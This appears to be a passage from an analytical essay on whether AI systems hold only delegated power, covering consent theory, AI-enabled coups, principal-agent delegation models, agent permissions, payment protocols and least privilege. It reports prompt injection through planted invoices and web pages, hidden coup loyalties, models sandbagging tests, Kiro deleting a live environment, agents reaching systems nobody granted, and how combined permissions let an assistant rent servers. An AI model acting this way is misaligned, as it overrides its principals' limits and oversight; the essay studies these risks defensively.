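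The philosopher Steven Lukes made a deeper objection in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He argued that political scientists had mostly studied who won open disputes, and sometimes how powerful people kept issues off the agenda. He added a third form of power, in which the powerful shape what people want so that no grievance arises. One of his examples was Matthew Crenson's research on air pollution in two neighbouring towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a clean-air law in 1949, but Gary, which depended on the company U.S. Steel, waited until 1962. For years the company hardly had to do anything, because its reputation discouraged people from raising the subject.

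Martin places Sharp's theory in the first of Lukes's categories because it concerns behaviour and open refusal. People who don't think they have anything to refuse won't withdraw their cooperation. Lukes's approach is hard to apply because it requires knowing what people would want if nobody had influenced them, and an observer can easily mistake a preference he dislikes for a manipulated one. His argument is easier to support in a case like Gary's, where a similar town next door behaved differently.

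Some writers believe that AI already has power of this kind. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites Lukes and describes advanced AI systems as wielding power in their own right. It proposes that the law treat these systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises, but doesn't claim that they are conscious or deserve the rights of persons. Most of its examples, such as screening job applicants and approving loans, are tasks that companies assigned to software, so they fit the delegation argument. Its claim that AI can structure people's preferences is a bigger problem for that argument, because a company may decide to install a system that selects the news while nobody decides, or notices, what readers will come to want as a result.

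### What an AI system needs from people

La Boétie's questions to the tyrant's subjects apply well to an AI system. It runs on computers that people built and maintain, uses electricity that people supply, and reaches the world through accounts that people opened. It has no legal standing, so it needs a person or a company to sign a contract or own a bank account. The staff of the small company could stop the banking copy by cancelling its password or asking the bank to freeze the account, without having to outwit it.

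This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but less strongly than it first appears. A dictator is constrained because he needs the cooperation of many thousands of people and would find it hard to replace them all. An AI system may lack this constraint, because it may need only one willing owner and one company that rents out computers. If a hundred firms refuse to run a model and one agrees, the model still runs.

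People can also cooperate without knowing it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on electricity and hardware that people kept supplying, but nobody supplied either for that purpose. Power station engineers don't choose which programs their electricity will run, and they can't withhold it from one badly behaved agent without cutting off everyone else on the same line. People can withdraw cooperation selectively only if they know what they are contributing to. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) makes the related point that legislatures can safely delegate to institutions such as central banks because legislatures can monitor them, judge their performance and revoke their authority. Rost expects all three to become harder if the delegate understands its principal much better than the principal understands it.

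### When rulers no longer need helpers

AI could also free human rulers from their dependence on other people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI would let a very small group, or even one person, seize a country, including an established democracy. Filan (2025) interviewed Davidson about the paper in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

Their argument starts from the same fact as the consent theory. People who seize power have always needed others to help them or at least stand aside, and those others can refuse. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could weaken this check:

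- Heads of government or military leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- The people who build AI could give it hidden loyalties, so that military robots pass every security test and later take part in a coup.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design, strategy and propaganda.

The first of these is essentially Arendt's exception, and it also revives an old objection to Sharp. According to Martin, the sociologist Koen Koch argued in 1984 that a modern state concentrates so many resources in its own machinery that losing popular support would make little difference. Martin replied that Koch had misunderstood the theory, because Sharp included the state's own police, soldiers and officials among the people whose consent the ruler needs. That reply depends on people doing the state's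 work, so Koch would be right if software did most of it.

Such systems don't yet exist. Agents still fail at many office tasks that take a person a few hours, and an army needs drivers, mechanics and guards as well as clerks. The paper is about AI that is more broadly capable than people, and nobody knows when it will arrive or how quickly armies would trust it. But a ruler could outlast a strike without replacing everyone, if he had enough machines to keep essential services running and the streets under control until the strikers ran out of money.

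A commenter on the paper's page on the forum LessWrong argued that anyone who uses AI to seize a country has to trust the AI to hand the country over, and can't easily use human staff to keep it in check at the same time. The commenter therefore thought that an attempted coup by people would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. This makes coups harder only if the plotters worry about it. But it does mean that a dictator with an automated army, who no longer depends on the opinion of his guards, still depends on the behaviour of the system and on the engineers who can change it.

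Davidson and his co-authors want to restore refusal in another form. They propose that developers train AI systems not to help with coups, that auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most capable systems. A machine that refuses an illegal order could be more reliable than a soldier, since it has no family to threaten and no fear of prison. But a commander who wants to corrupt an army must deal with thousands of soldiers who each judge for themselves. Copies of a model share the same training, so whoever can retrain the model can remove the refusal from every copy at once.

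### Which dependence lasts

Automation makes rulers and owners less dependent on large numbers of workers. Each job that a machine can do, even badly, reduces the damage that a strike or mutiny can cause. If this happened across both the economy and the state, people would lose influence without a coup, a possibility known as *gradual disempowerment*.

AI systems will still need electricity and hardware however capable they become, but they may not always need people to provide them. They depend on human cooperation to the extent that people who could refuse still do the jobs that keep them running. Chip factories, power grids and repairs all now need a great many people, which currently supports the argument that AI's power comes only from what humans delegate.

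Legal standing depends on what other people accept, which Hume called opinion. Better reasoning alone can't secure it, just as it can't replace a second signature that a bank requires. An AI system can act through a company that has the right to own property, but somebody must own or run the company, and courts and banks can require a human to be responsible for it. That requirement lasts only as long as officials are willing and able to enforce it, so it would do little to stop someone who had already automated the police.

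## How do organisations bound the authority they delegate?

A ruler's helpers can bring him down by refusing to work, but employers more often have trouble with employees who keep working partly for their own benefit. Economists call this the *principal-agent problem*. An agent is anyone who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, and until recently agents were nearly always people.

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one party engages another to perform a service that involves delegating some decisions. Suppose the small company's finance director lets a marketing manager decide how much to spend on each advertising campaign. He knows better than she does what a campaign needs, but he also likes big campaigns because they look good when he applies for his next job. Hidden information and diverging interests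 like these cause trouble mainly in combination. If she knew what he knows, she could set the right budget herself, and if he wanted only what she wants, she could leave the decision to him.

Jensen and Meckling divided the cost of such a relationship into three parts. *Monitoring costs* are what the principal spends to keep the agent in line, through observation, budget limits and operating rules. *Bonding costs* are what the agent spends to reassure the principal, such as by hiring an outside auditor to vouch for the agent's accounts. The *residual loss* is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve her best. If the director spends €3,000 a year checking campaigns, and the manager spends €500 documenting them and still wastes €4,000, the agency cost is €7,500. Spending another €3,000 on checks that prevented only €1,000 of waste would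 leave the company worse off, so even a well-run firm tolerates some waste.

### How tight should a limit be?

Economists often trace the theory of how much freedom to give a subordinate to Bengt Holmström's doctoral thesis, according to *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018). Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano developed it further in 1991. In the standard version, the right action is a number *θ* (theta) between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The manager sees *θ* and the director doesn't. Her loss is the square of the distance between his action and *θ*, so doubling the error quadruples her loss. He always prefers an action that exceeds *θ* by a fixed amount *b*, his bias. She can't pay him to behave differently, so she can only choose which actions to allow.

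Let 1 stand for €100,000 and let *b* be 0.25. When a campaign needs €40,000, the manager wants to spend €65,000. The director could do any of the following:

- She could decide alone. Her best choice is the middle, 0.5, and her expected loss is the average squared distance between *θ* and 0.5, which is 1/12, or 0.083.
- She could let him choose freely. He overshoots by 0.25 every time, so she loses 0.25², or 0.0625.
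- She could cap his spending at 0.75. When *θ* is below 0.5 he still gets his way, and she loses 0.0625. When *θ* is above 0.5 he wants more than 0.75 and has to stop there, so he is somewhere between 0.25 too high and 0.25 too low. The square of that error averages 0.021. The two halves are equally likely, so her expected loss is 0.042.

The capped manager costs her half as much as deciding alone. To see why 0.75 is the best cap, call the cap *c*. The manager hits it whenever *θ* is above *c* − *b*, and the director's expected loss is

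*b*²(*c* − *b*) + [(1 − *c*)³ + *b*³] / 3

where the first term covers the campaigns on which he chooses freely and the second covers the ones on which he hits the cap. As *c* rises, the loss changes at the rate *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero when *c* = 1 − *b*. There is also a way to see this without calculus. When the manager hits a cap of 0.75, the director can infer that *θ* is between 0.5 and 1. Her best guess would then be 0.75, which is what he is already spending.

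| Manager's bias (*b*) | Loss if director decides alone | Loss if manager chooses freely | Best cap | Loss under best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.75 | 0.042 |
| 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.60 | 0.075 |
| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.083 |

The best cap gets lower as the manager's interests move further from the director's. At a bias of 0.4, the director loses almost twice as much with an uncapped manager as when deciding alone, but does slightly better with a capped manager than with none. At a bias of 0.5, the manager always wants at least 0.5, which is also the best cap, so he has no choice.

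The director in this model knows the size of the bias. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, object that this is unrealistic for AI systems. If the bias in the same model is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, the best cap is about 0.71, compared with 0.75 for a known bias of 0.25. The average bias is the same, but the loss grows with the square of the bias, so the larger value counts for more. Someone unsure of an AI system's aims therefore has a reason to set a tighter limit, even if her average estimate of the bias stays the same.

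A cap isn't always the best limit. In an example adapted from Jia's *Random Cap* (2026), each campaign needs either €40,000 or €90,000, with equal probability, and the manager always wants €10,000 more. If the director allows only those two amounts, he picks the one closer to what he wants, which is the right amount in both cases. The best cap is €90,000, but it would let him spend €50,000 on the smaller campaigns. If the director knows only the average need, Jia shows that she gets the best worst-case guarantee by drawing a cap at random and announcing it before the manager chooses. Any fixed cap does especially badly under some pattern of needs. Companies rarely set spending limits by lottery, as Jia admits.

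A limit on the total can also work where separate limits fail. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) covers an agent with a bias of 0.5 or more who makes two decisions at once, such as how much to spend on each of two campaigns. Separate caps would leave him no freedom, but a joint budget lets him use his knowledge of which campaign needs more to divide the money. AI agents need a limit on the total too, because a cap on each payment doesn't limit what an agent can spend across a thousand small ones.

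### Advice and vetoes

The director could keep the decision and ask the manager for advice, but with a bias of 0.25 she would learn nothing. Suppose he reports that a campaign needs either "a lot" or "a little". Wherever she draws the line between the two, he will exaggerate when a campaign falls just below it. Each time she allows for that, the line moves lower, until he says "a lot" about every campaign. Her loss is then 0.083, the same as without advice, compared with 0.0625 if she let him choose freely. With a bias of 0.1, the two-way report gives her some information, but she still loses 0.031 by relying on it, compared with 0.010 if she delegates.

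*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that a principal should hand a decision to a better-informed agent instead of asking for his advice, as long as their conflict of interest isn't too large relative to her own uncertainty. It also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. One reason is that an agent who expects a veto proposes whatever will get through, so his proposals reveal less of what he knows.

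A company that requires a person to approve each of an AI agent's actions keeps a veto. Dessein's result is a reason to doubt this arrangement only if the agent's proposals change with what the reviewer is likely to accept. Training a model on human approval may have this effect. But a veto also stops plain mistakes, which the well-informed agent in Dessein's model doesn't make.

### Who really decides

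Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal and an agent each spend effort investigating possible projects, and each learns either everything about them or nothing. If the principal learns everything, she picks her favourite project, overruling the agent if necessary. If she learns nothing, she approves whatever the agent proposes, because a project she picked blindly could be much worse.

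Suppose the director has time to investigate only one in ten of the manager's proposals. She keeps the right to overrule all ten, but in practice he decides the nine she doesn't investigate. If his favourite projects are worth 60% as much to her as her own favourites, and he always researches his proposals thoroughly, she gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 64% of what she would get if she investigated everything, before accounting for the value of her time.

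This complicates the claim that an AI system has only the power people delegate to it. The director knowingly let the manager make proposals, but she had so little time to check them that she was also letting him decide, perhaps without ever noticing. If he were an AI agent, the company's records would show a person approving every action, even though the software controlled nine in ten of them.

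Aghion and Tirole list several things that shift real authority to subordinates. A principal with too many subordinates can't investigate each one's proposals, and urgent decisions leave her no time to do so. Bosses intervene less when several of them have to agree first. Getting involved late also weakens a principal's control. For example, an outside examiner who first sees a thesis when it is finished usually has to accept it.

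Giving up control can also improve a manager's work, because a manager who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to investigate. The boss may therefore get better proposals by checking less, and may even do best to give up the right to overrule him. Employees also value making their own decisions, and some will accept lower pay in return. Neither reason for giving up control applies to the banking copy, which does the same work whether or not anyone overrules it and doesn't have to be persuaded to take the job. A company can therefore keep formal authority over an AI agent without losing effort or goodwill. Giving up that authority would mostly save its own people's time.

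An organisation may limit the authority it gives an AI in order to keep its employees motivated. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by the economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans, models an employer who can give a decision to an employee or to an AI. The employee has little reason to study a question that the AI will settle, so an employer who wants him to keep learning about the options is more likely to leave the decision with him, and may even invest less in making the AI reliable. This reason for limiting the AI's authority applies only in companies that still need the employee's knowledge.

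### The rules that firms use

Companies apply these ideas through ordinary rules, such as spending limits, which act as caps. Escalation rules make the manager pass unusual or expensive cases upwards, so that the director's one investigation in ten goes to the cases that matter most. Under separation of duties, the person who approves a payment doesn't also check the bank statement, so a thief needs an accomplice. Auditors examine a sample of decisions afterwards. New employees on probation earn responsibility gradually, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI systems to.

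Under another arrangement, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the agent acts without asking, and the principal can stop him later. She does so only when she finds that the damage outweighs the trouble of stopping him. A legislature's power to impeach a president works this way. The easier a decision is to undo, the more control the principal keeps. For example, a bank that holds large payments for a day gives the finance director more real authority over them without requiring her to approve anything.

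Some firms now apply similar rules to AI agents. ExxonMobil's permission levels, described earlier, work like a cap. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, report that Walmart uses agents from Pactum AI for a large tail of its supplier negotiations. If these are mostly small contracts, this fits Aghion and Tirole's prediction that principals would delegate the decisions that matter least to them. Aghion and Tirole observed that firms usually let divisions handle purchasing but keep union bargaining and long-term investment at headquarters.

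Trumpler and colleagues also ran AI agents through the beer distribution game, a classroom exercise in which firms along a supply chain order stock from one another. They scored each agent's autonomy and found it only weakly related to costs. More autonomy helped the firms furthest from the customer and hurt the ones nearest. The game is a simulation, but it suggests that a company can't set one level of autonomy that works everywhere.

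*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, proposes fitting the limits to the task. Like ExxonMobil's reviewers, it would allow less freedom where nobody can undo the result, but it would also allow more where someone can easily check it, as with a mathematical proof. It also raises the question of how many AI agents one person can oversee before she tires and misses errors, a limit managers call the *span of control*. Knowing that limit would show a company how much of its formal authority it can actually exercise.

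Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a formula for putting an AI on probation. The organisation acts on a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and that of a trusted older method, and raises or lowers the AI's weight as evidence comes in. If the AI recommends holding 60% of a fund in shares, the older method recommends 40%, and the AI's weight is a quarter, the fund holds 45%. The weight depends mainly on the AI's checked record and the risk involved, and relies little on the confidence the AI reports. In tests on artificial data, the method scored best on the paper's own measure of good governance, except when the AI was persistently poor. In that case, a simpler rule that retreated quickly to the older method did better. Averaging suits decisions about amounts, such as how much of a fund to hold in shares, but not yes-or-no decisions, such as whether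 to delete a database.

### Is an AI agent like an employee?

Many of these rules work on people because people have something to lose. Suppose an employee could gain €1,000 from a false expense claim, and auditors check 5% of claims. If he cares only about his expected gain, the audit deters him only if getting caught would cost him more than €19,000, since 95% of €1,000 equals 5% of €19,000. Losing his job and reputation could easily cost him that much, so a small audit is enough. The banking copy has no salary or reputation to lose, and nobody can sue it. Auditing its payments can still find errors for someone to fix, but the threat of an audit doesn't deter it. The company therefore has to check more of the payments or limit the harm each bad one can do.

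Penalties can still affect the people who supply an AI agent. The company can cancel its contract with the vendor, and a court can make the vendor pay damages. A vendor could also offer to compensate customers for its agents' mistakes, which would be a bonding cost in Jensen and Meckling's sense. But the vendor has thousands of customers, so it may care much less about losing a small one than the marketing manager cares about losing his only job.

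When a company delegates decisions to an AI system, the vendor also has some of the control that employers normally keep, because it trained the system and set the boundaries of what it will recommend. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, calls this *stacked delegation*. Park tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and one from Meta both before and after the training that vendors use to instil values such as honesty and harm avoidance. Across 20 either-or business decisions, Meta's model was much less able to switch its recommendation after that training, even when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. The commercial models were about as rigid as the trained Meta model, or more so. The training also changed whose interests Meta's model put first when asked to rank them. Some rigidity is welcome, as when a model refuses to help with fraud. A company that trains and runs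 its own model could avoid much of the vendor's control and the rigidity that comes with it. Other companies depend partly on the vendor for the usual remedy for a misbehaving agent, which is to redesign its incentives.

An AI agent can be biased without having selfish motives. The DeepMind researchers think most current agents have no hidden agenda, but designers can give a system a goal that only roughly matches what they want, and the system may then find a way to score well without doing the job. The cap model covers such errors as long as they run in one direction. It is less useful when an agent pays the wrong supplier, because a €500 spending limit won't stop a €400 payment.

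Separation of duties relies on two people making unrelated mistakes. If two clerks each miss one false invoice in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one in a hundred gets past both. If one copy of a model approves invoices and another copy checks them, they may well miss the same ones, and then the failure rate stays close to one in ten. A trick that fools the approver will probably fool the checker too. Giving the copies different information would help somewhat. Giving one of the jobs to a person would help more, as would giving it to a simple program that rejects any bank account missing from an approved list.

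No contract or set of instructions covers everything, and employees fill the gaps with common sense. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, argues that people can do this because law and culture supply the missing terms. A worker hired to move boxes will walk around a vase in his way, though his contract doesn't mention vases, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock it over. The paper predates today's language models, which have learned a great deal of this common sense from human writing. Even so, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did something that nearly any person taking the same test would have known was not allowed.

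Software is easier to supervise than people in other ways. The company can log everything the banking copy does. Before the copy handles any money, staff can give it a thousand test invoices, change one detail at a time and see what it pays. They can then install the exact version that passed, whereas a new clerk may work differently from the last one. This makes monitoring far cheaper, but the test results hold only for that version and for similar invoices. *Intelligent AI Delegation* also cites experiments in which models recognised that they were being tested, or deliberately did worse on a test.

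Herrmann and colleagues try to work out when an AI system is good enough to delegate to despite such doubts. They compare how accurate its beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its *reach*, meaning the range of things it can do. They prove that being willing to hand over any decision at all requires near-perfect agreement in values and great trust in the system's judgement. Handing over one kind of decision requires much less. For example, people sensibly use financial advisers who know more than they do, even though they would rather not pay the fees. The result supports the old practice of giving employees a job description instead of unlimited authority.

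Company rules written for people work less well for agents that can do more than the people they act for. A €500 spending limit makes sense for a clerk because spending money is the main way a clerk can do damage, but an AI agent with a command line can do plenty of damage without spending anything. An agent that can do more than its principal also gets into situations she would never have faced, and Herrmann and colleagues show that these can make delegation a bad bet even if she trusts its values and judgement.

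## What is handed over with code execution, web access and payments?

Suppose the small company wants an AI agent to handle customer complaints. The finance director could allow it only one action, refunding an order up to €50. If the company ships 200 orders a day and each order can be refunded only once, the agent can't lose more than €10,000 a day, and a daily cap could lower that limit. Or she could give the agent a browser logged in to the online shop's admin account, so that it makes refunds the way a clerk does. This is quicker to set up and copes with cases nobody planned for. But the same account can change prices, export the customer list and delete products, so she would be delegating all of those powers when she meant to delegate only refunds.

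The difference grows when the company switches to a better model. The refund function still only makes refunds, but a more capable agent can find more uses for the same browser login without anyone at the company having to approve anything. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people choose what to connect. However, the power that comes with a general tool such as a browser depends partly on how capable the agent is.

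### Browsers, code and money

A website usually treats anyone who has logged in as the account holder, and it often has no way to distinguish an agent from a person. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that sites could confirm where they came from. A shop that wanted to let agents browse but not buy would have had trouble enforcing that rule.

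An agent that can execute code can write tools it wasn't given. For example, if it has no tool for sending messages, it may be able to write a short program that contacts a mail service. The code's effects depend mostly on the machine's network access. On an isolated machine, the code can change only the files there, but on a company's network, it can call every service that accepts requests from that machine.

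An agent that can make payments can pay people to do what it can't, such as visit a warehouse. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), OpenAI's coding agents could eventually buy access to other companies' software, or more computing time for running AI models, within limits set by the user. Such purchases could let an agent do more work itself.

### How small permissions combine

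Suppose the company also gives a travel assistant three permissions. It can read the office mailbox to find booking confirmations, use a browser to look up timetables, and spend up to €30 a month on seat reservations. A manager who considered each permission separately would probably approve all three.

Together, these permissions let the assistant open accounts in the company's name. It can fill in a sign-up form in the browser, read the confirmation code in the mailbox and pay the first month's fee with the card. For €20 it could rent a server and run software there around the clock, outside the company's systems. An employee would need the director's signature to take on a new supplier, but nobody thought to ask whether the assistant should. The permission to read emails matters most, although it looked the safest, because many websites accept access to a mailbox as proof of identity.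 With just the mailbox and the browser, the assistant could reset the passwords of many accounts registered to that address.

A travel assistant would rarely have a reason to do any of this, and most combinations of permissions are harmless. But an agent with 20 permissions has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible sets of three, and a manager who approves the permissions one at a time hasn't considered any of these combinations.

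### How people grant access

Many agents connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program called an MCP server gives the agent a list of tools with a description of each, such as "list events" and "create event" for a calendar. The model picks a tool and fills in the details, and the server carries out the request. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents they studied supported MCP. An MCP tool can be limited to refunds of up to €50 or able to run any command, so using MCP doesn't in itself make an agent's access narrow.

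The owner of the software can still limit an agent's access. WordPress.com began letting agents edit and publish customers' websites through MCP in March 2026, according to Observatory Agent Phenomenology's *Agentworld* (2026), a news roundup that is a weak source because AI agents write it. Customers can switch each operation on or off, an agent with the contributor role can write drafts but not publish them, and posts written by AI stay drafts by default.

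A company can also limit an agent's credentials by giving it a token, a string of characters that allows only certain operations and expires after an hour, instead of a password that opens the whole account. It can run the agent in a *sandbox*, a computing environment closed off from other systems. ChatGPT Agent worked in a virtual computer with limited network access. Developers documented a sandbox or similar isolation for only nine of the 30 agents.

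The last common safeguard is a prompt for the user to approve an action, which helps only while people leave it switched on. Three command-line agents asked for approval before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands. Four browser agents asked only before risky steps such as logging in or paying. ChatGPT Agent asked before a checkout, whereas Perplexity's Comet browser carried on without asking once the user had started it.

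Staufer and colleagues rate autonomy by how much is left for the user to do, from level 1, where the user directs the work and makes the decisions, to level 5, where the user only watches. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business agents often changed level. Staff set them up at level 1 or 2, but an incoming email or a database change could then start them at levels 3 to 5 with nobody involved in that run. HubSpot's agents required approval by default but could run without it when an event triggered them. They worked mainly inside the customer's own databases, which limited the harm they could do elsewhere.

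Developers of 20 agents documented a way to pause or stop them. Four agents that ran on their own had no such documentation, and on some business platforms the only option was to stop every agent at once. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and didn't test the agents, so they may have missed some safeguards. Their index also predates the products of 2026.

### Payment schemes for agents

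Anyone with an ordinary card number can try to pay almost any merchant, up to the card's limit. Payment companies have been working on card credentials with narrower permissions for AI agents since 2025.

Stripe, OpenAI and Meta created the Agentic Commerce Protocol, according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* page. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes how payments work under it. The buyer chooses an item and a saved card in ChatGPT. OpenAI then sends the merchant's payment processor a request that names the merchant and the checkout session, with a maximum amount and an expiry time. The processor returns a token that is valid only for that purchase. OpenAI sets the maximum from what the buyer has selected, so the buyer is delegating a specific action, a single payment to that shop up to that amount.

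OpenAI retired Instant Checkout, the ChatGPT feature built on the protocol, in March 2026. *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reports that the feature was prone to errors and that few merchants adopted it because OpenAI charged them 4% of each sale.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) also covers purchases made while the user is away. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two signed records called mandates. The checkout mandate specifies what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate specifies how much it may pay and to whom. A user who is present sees the final basket and signs both. A user who will be away signs "open" mandates in advance, which contain only limits. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a final version with its own digital key and presents both versions. The merchant and the payment companies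 check the purchase against the limits and refuse it if it falls outside.

The limits listed on AP2's *Payment Mandate* page include an amount range for each payment, a set of allowed payees, a frequency, a window of dates and a total budget. With the page's sample values, twelve monthly payments of up to $100.50 could come to $1,206, but the budget caps the total at $1,000. Another sample mandate covers up to $200 at one shop and expires after an hour.

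AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. It requires ordinary code to do the checking, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. The user's consent screen must not depend on a language model either. If there is a dispute, the signed mandates and receipts are evidence of what the user approved and what the agent bought.

The card networks have similar plans. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that Visa would replace the card number with a digital stand-in that confirms the customer's chosen agent may act for them, and would enforce purchase limits set by the customer. Mastercard ties each transaction to a specific authorised agent, with permissions that the user defines. Visa (2026) announced in June that it would bring its payments to OpenAI's products, with controls such as spending limits, merchant categories and required approvals. Ortutay and Sweet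 write that ChatGPT could then potentially buy from any merchant that accepts Visa. Axios noted that, at the time, the two companies didn't know exactly what users would see.

Visa's product chief, Jack Forestell, told Ortutay and Sweet that disputes will still depend on whether the customer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. In the new kind of dispute, the customer and merchant both did their part, but something went wrong in between. Visa is changing the data it collects to handle these cases.

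All these schemes are good at limiting how much an agent spends, but a low cap does little to limit what the agent can do with the money. The travel assistant's €30 limit didn't prevent it from renting a server. A list of allowed payees that included only railways and airlines would have prevented this, even with a €3,000 limit.

### When an outsider borrows the agent's authority

The limits on an agent also determine how much a stranger can do through it. A language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text. Developers train models to ignore instructions inside documents, but the training doesn't always work, so an agent may follow instructions that somebody planted in a web page or an email. This attack is called *prompt injection*.

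A stranger could send the company an invoice containing a line that tells any AI reading it to pay a different account. The stranger has no login and no permission to spend the company's money, but if the copy of the model that handles its banking follows the instruction, the payment goes out with the company's full authority. Forged letters fool human clerks too, but an instruction that works on one copy of a model may well work at every company that uses that model.

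Staufer and colleagues report that security researchers found several weaknesses of this kind in Comet in 2025. One could make the browser carry out text on a malicious page as commands, and others let attackers use web addresses to extract data from services the user had connected. Developers of only seven of the 30 agents documented defences against prompt injection. *Agentworld* reports that attackers can also plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory that affect later sessions. It says over 90% of trials in one study were vulnerable, though the study used models from 2025 that developers have since replaced.

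The stranger's power still comes from what the company delegated to the agent, since an agent that can only draft replies gives an outsider little power. But the company never delegated anything to the stranger, who now decides how the agent uses its access. Better training makes this rarer, and a check outside the model limits the damage when it happens. If the company enforced the approved list of bank accounts, a planted sentence might still make the agent overpay a real supplier, but it couldn't make the agent pay the stranger.

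### An accident at Amazon

An agent can also do harm within its permissions when no outsider is involved. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, failed in one region after an engineer used Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. The Financial Times reported the incident in February 2026, and according to TechTarget, one of the newspaper's unnamed sources claimed that Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage reportedly lasted 13 hours (Engadget, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*).

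Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave an account the wrong permissions. It argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It called the event extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and reported no customer enquiries. In the Financial Times report *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

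Some employees described a second outage, involving an older tool called Amazon Q Developer. The Decoder quotes one as saying both were "small but entirely foreseeable" because engineers had let the agent work without intervening. Amazon denies that a second event affected its cloud business.

Amazon's explanation and the employees' account of the December failure can both be true, since the permissions were too broad and an agent used them. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same mistake but fairly points out that in this case an agent did. Companies often give engineers more access than they need and rely on their judgement not to use it. An engineer fixing a small fault in a live service will rarely consider deleting the service, but an agent working through possible fixes may. Permissions that were harmless when only people held them can therefore become dangerous when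 an agent is given the same ones.

Amazon responded with further safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend this kind of external limit and expect a company to add it after a small failure. But Amazon supplies access controls to its cloud customers and still got its own wrong. Whether Kiro's power was delegated depends on how we define delegation. Someone at Amazon had given the role its permissions, but apparently nobody had knowingly granted that much access.

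### Does least privilege leave a useful agent?

By Amazon's account, least privilege would have prevented the failure, because the role would not have had the extra permissions. But the rule requires someone to know in advance what a task needs. That is easy for refunds, but if the director asks an assistant to sort out her trip to Lisbon, nobody knows whether it will need her calendar, the airline's website or an email to the hotel. *Intelligent AI Delegation* adds that tasks needing a lot of background information expose more sensitive data. A general assistant is useful partly because it can read nearly everything, so permanently narrow permissions would make it much worse at its job.

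The conflict is smaller if permissions belong to the task and expire with it. If an assistant can draw on 20 permissions but holds only three at a time, there are 1,140 possible sets, but a person can consider just the one used for a task such as planning a trip. Programmers can let an agent work freely on a copy of their code and review its changes before they reach the live version. *Intelligent AI Delegation* distinguishes drafting an email from sending it, and flagging a database entry from deleting it. An assistant could have standing permission to draft and flag, but ask each time before it sends or deletes.

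Setting and checking those limits takes time, and people use a general assistant to save time. Forestell expects most of Visa's customers to approve their agents' purchases at first. He suggests that after a thousand approvals, an agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?"

An agent can therefore do almost any task under least privilege, provided that it never holds all its permissions at once and that its users keep up the effort of limiting them. Payments come closest to this, because the merchant, the card network and the bank can each refuse a transaction. Browsers are the hardest case because many websites offer only a login that opens the whole account.

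## Can an AI gain reach that nobody granted?

Amazon's coding agent used permissions that somebody had given it by mistake. But in 2026, agents that other organisations were testing or training got into systems that nobody had connected them to. That shouldn't happen if an AI's power comes only from what people delegate. Some AI safety researchers had expected agents to gain access that nobody gave them.

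### Why an agent might collect access

This expectation rests on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that a sufficiently goal-directed agent will tend to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist interference, since doing so helps with almost any objective (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*). Suppose the small company asks its travel assistant to find cheap flights. A bigger budget and access to more mailboxes would help, and the assistant can't finish if someone switches it off. The same would be true if its task were to chase unpaid bills.

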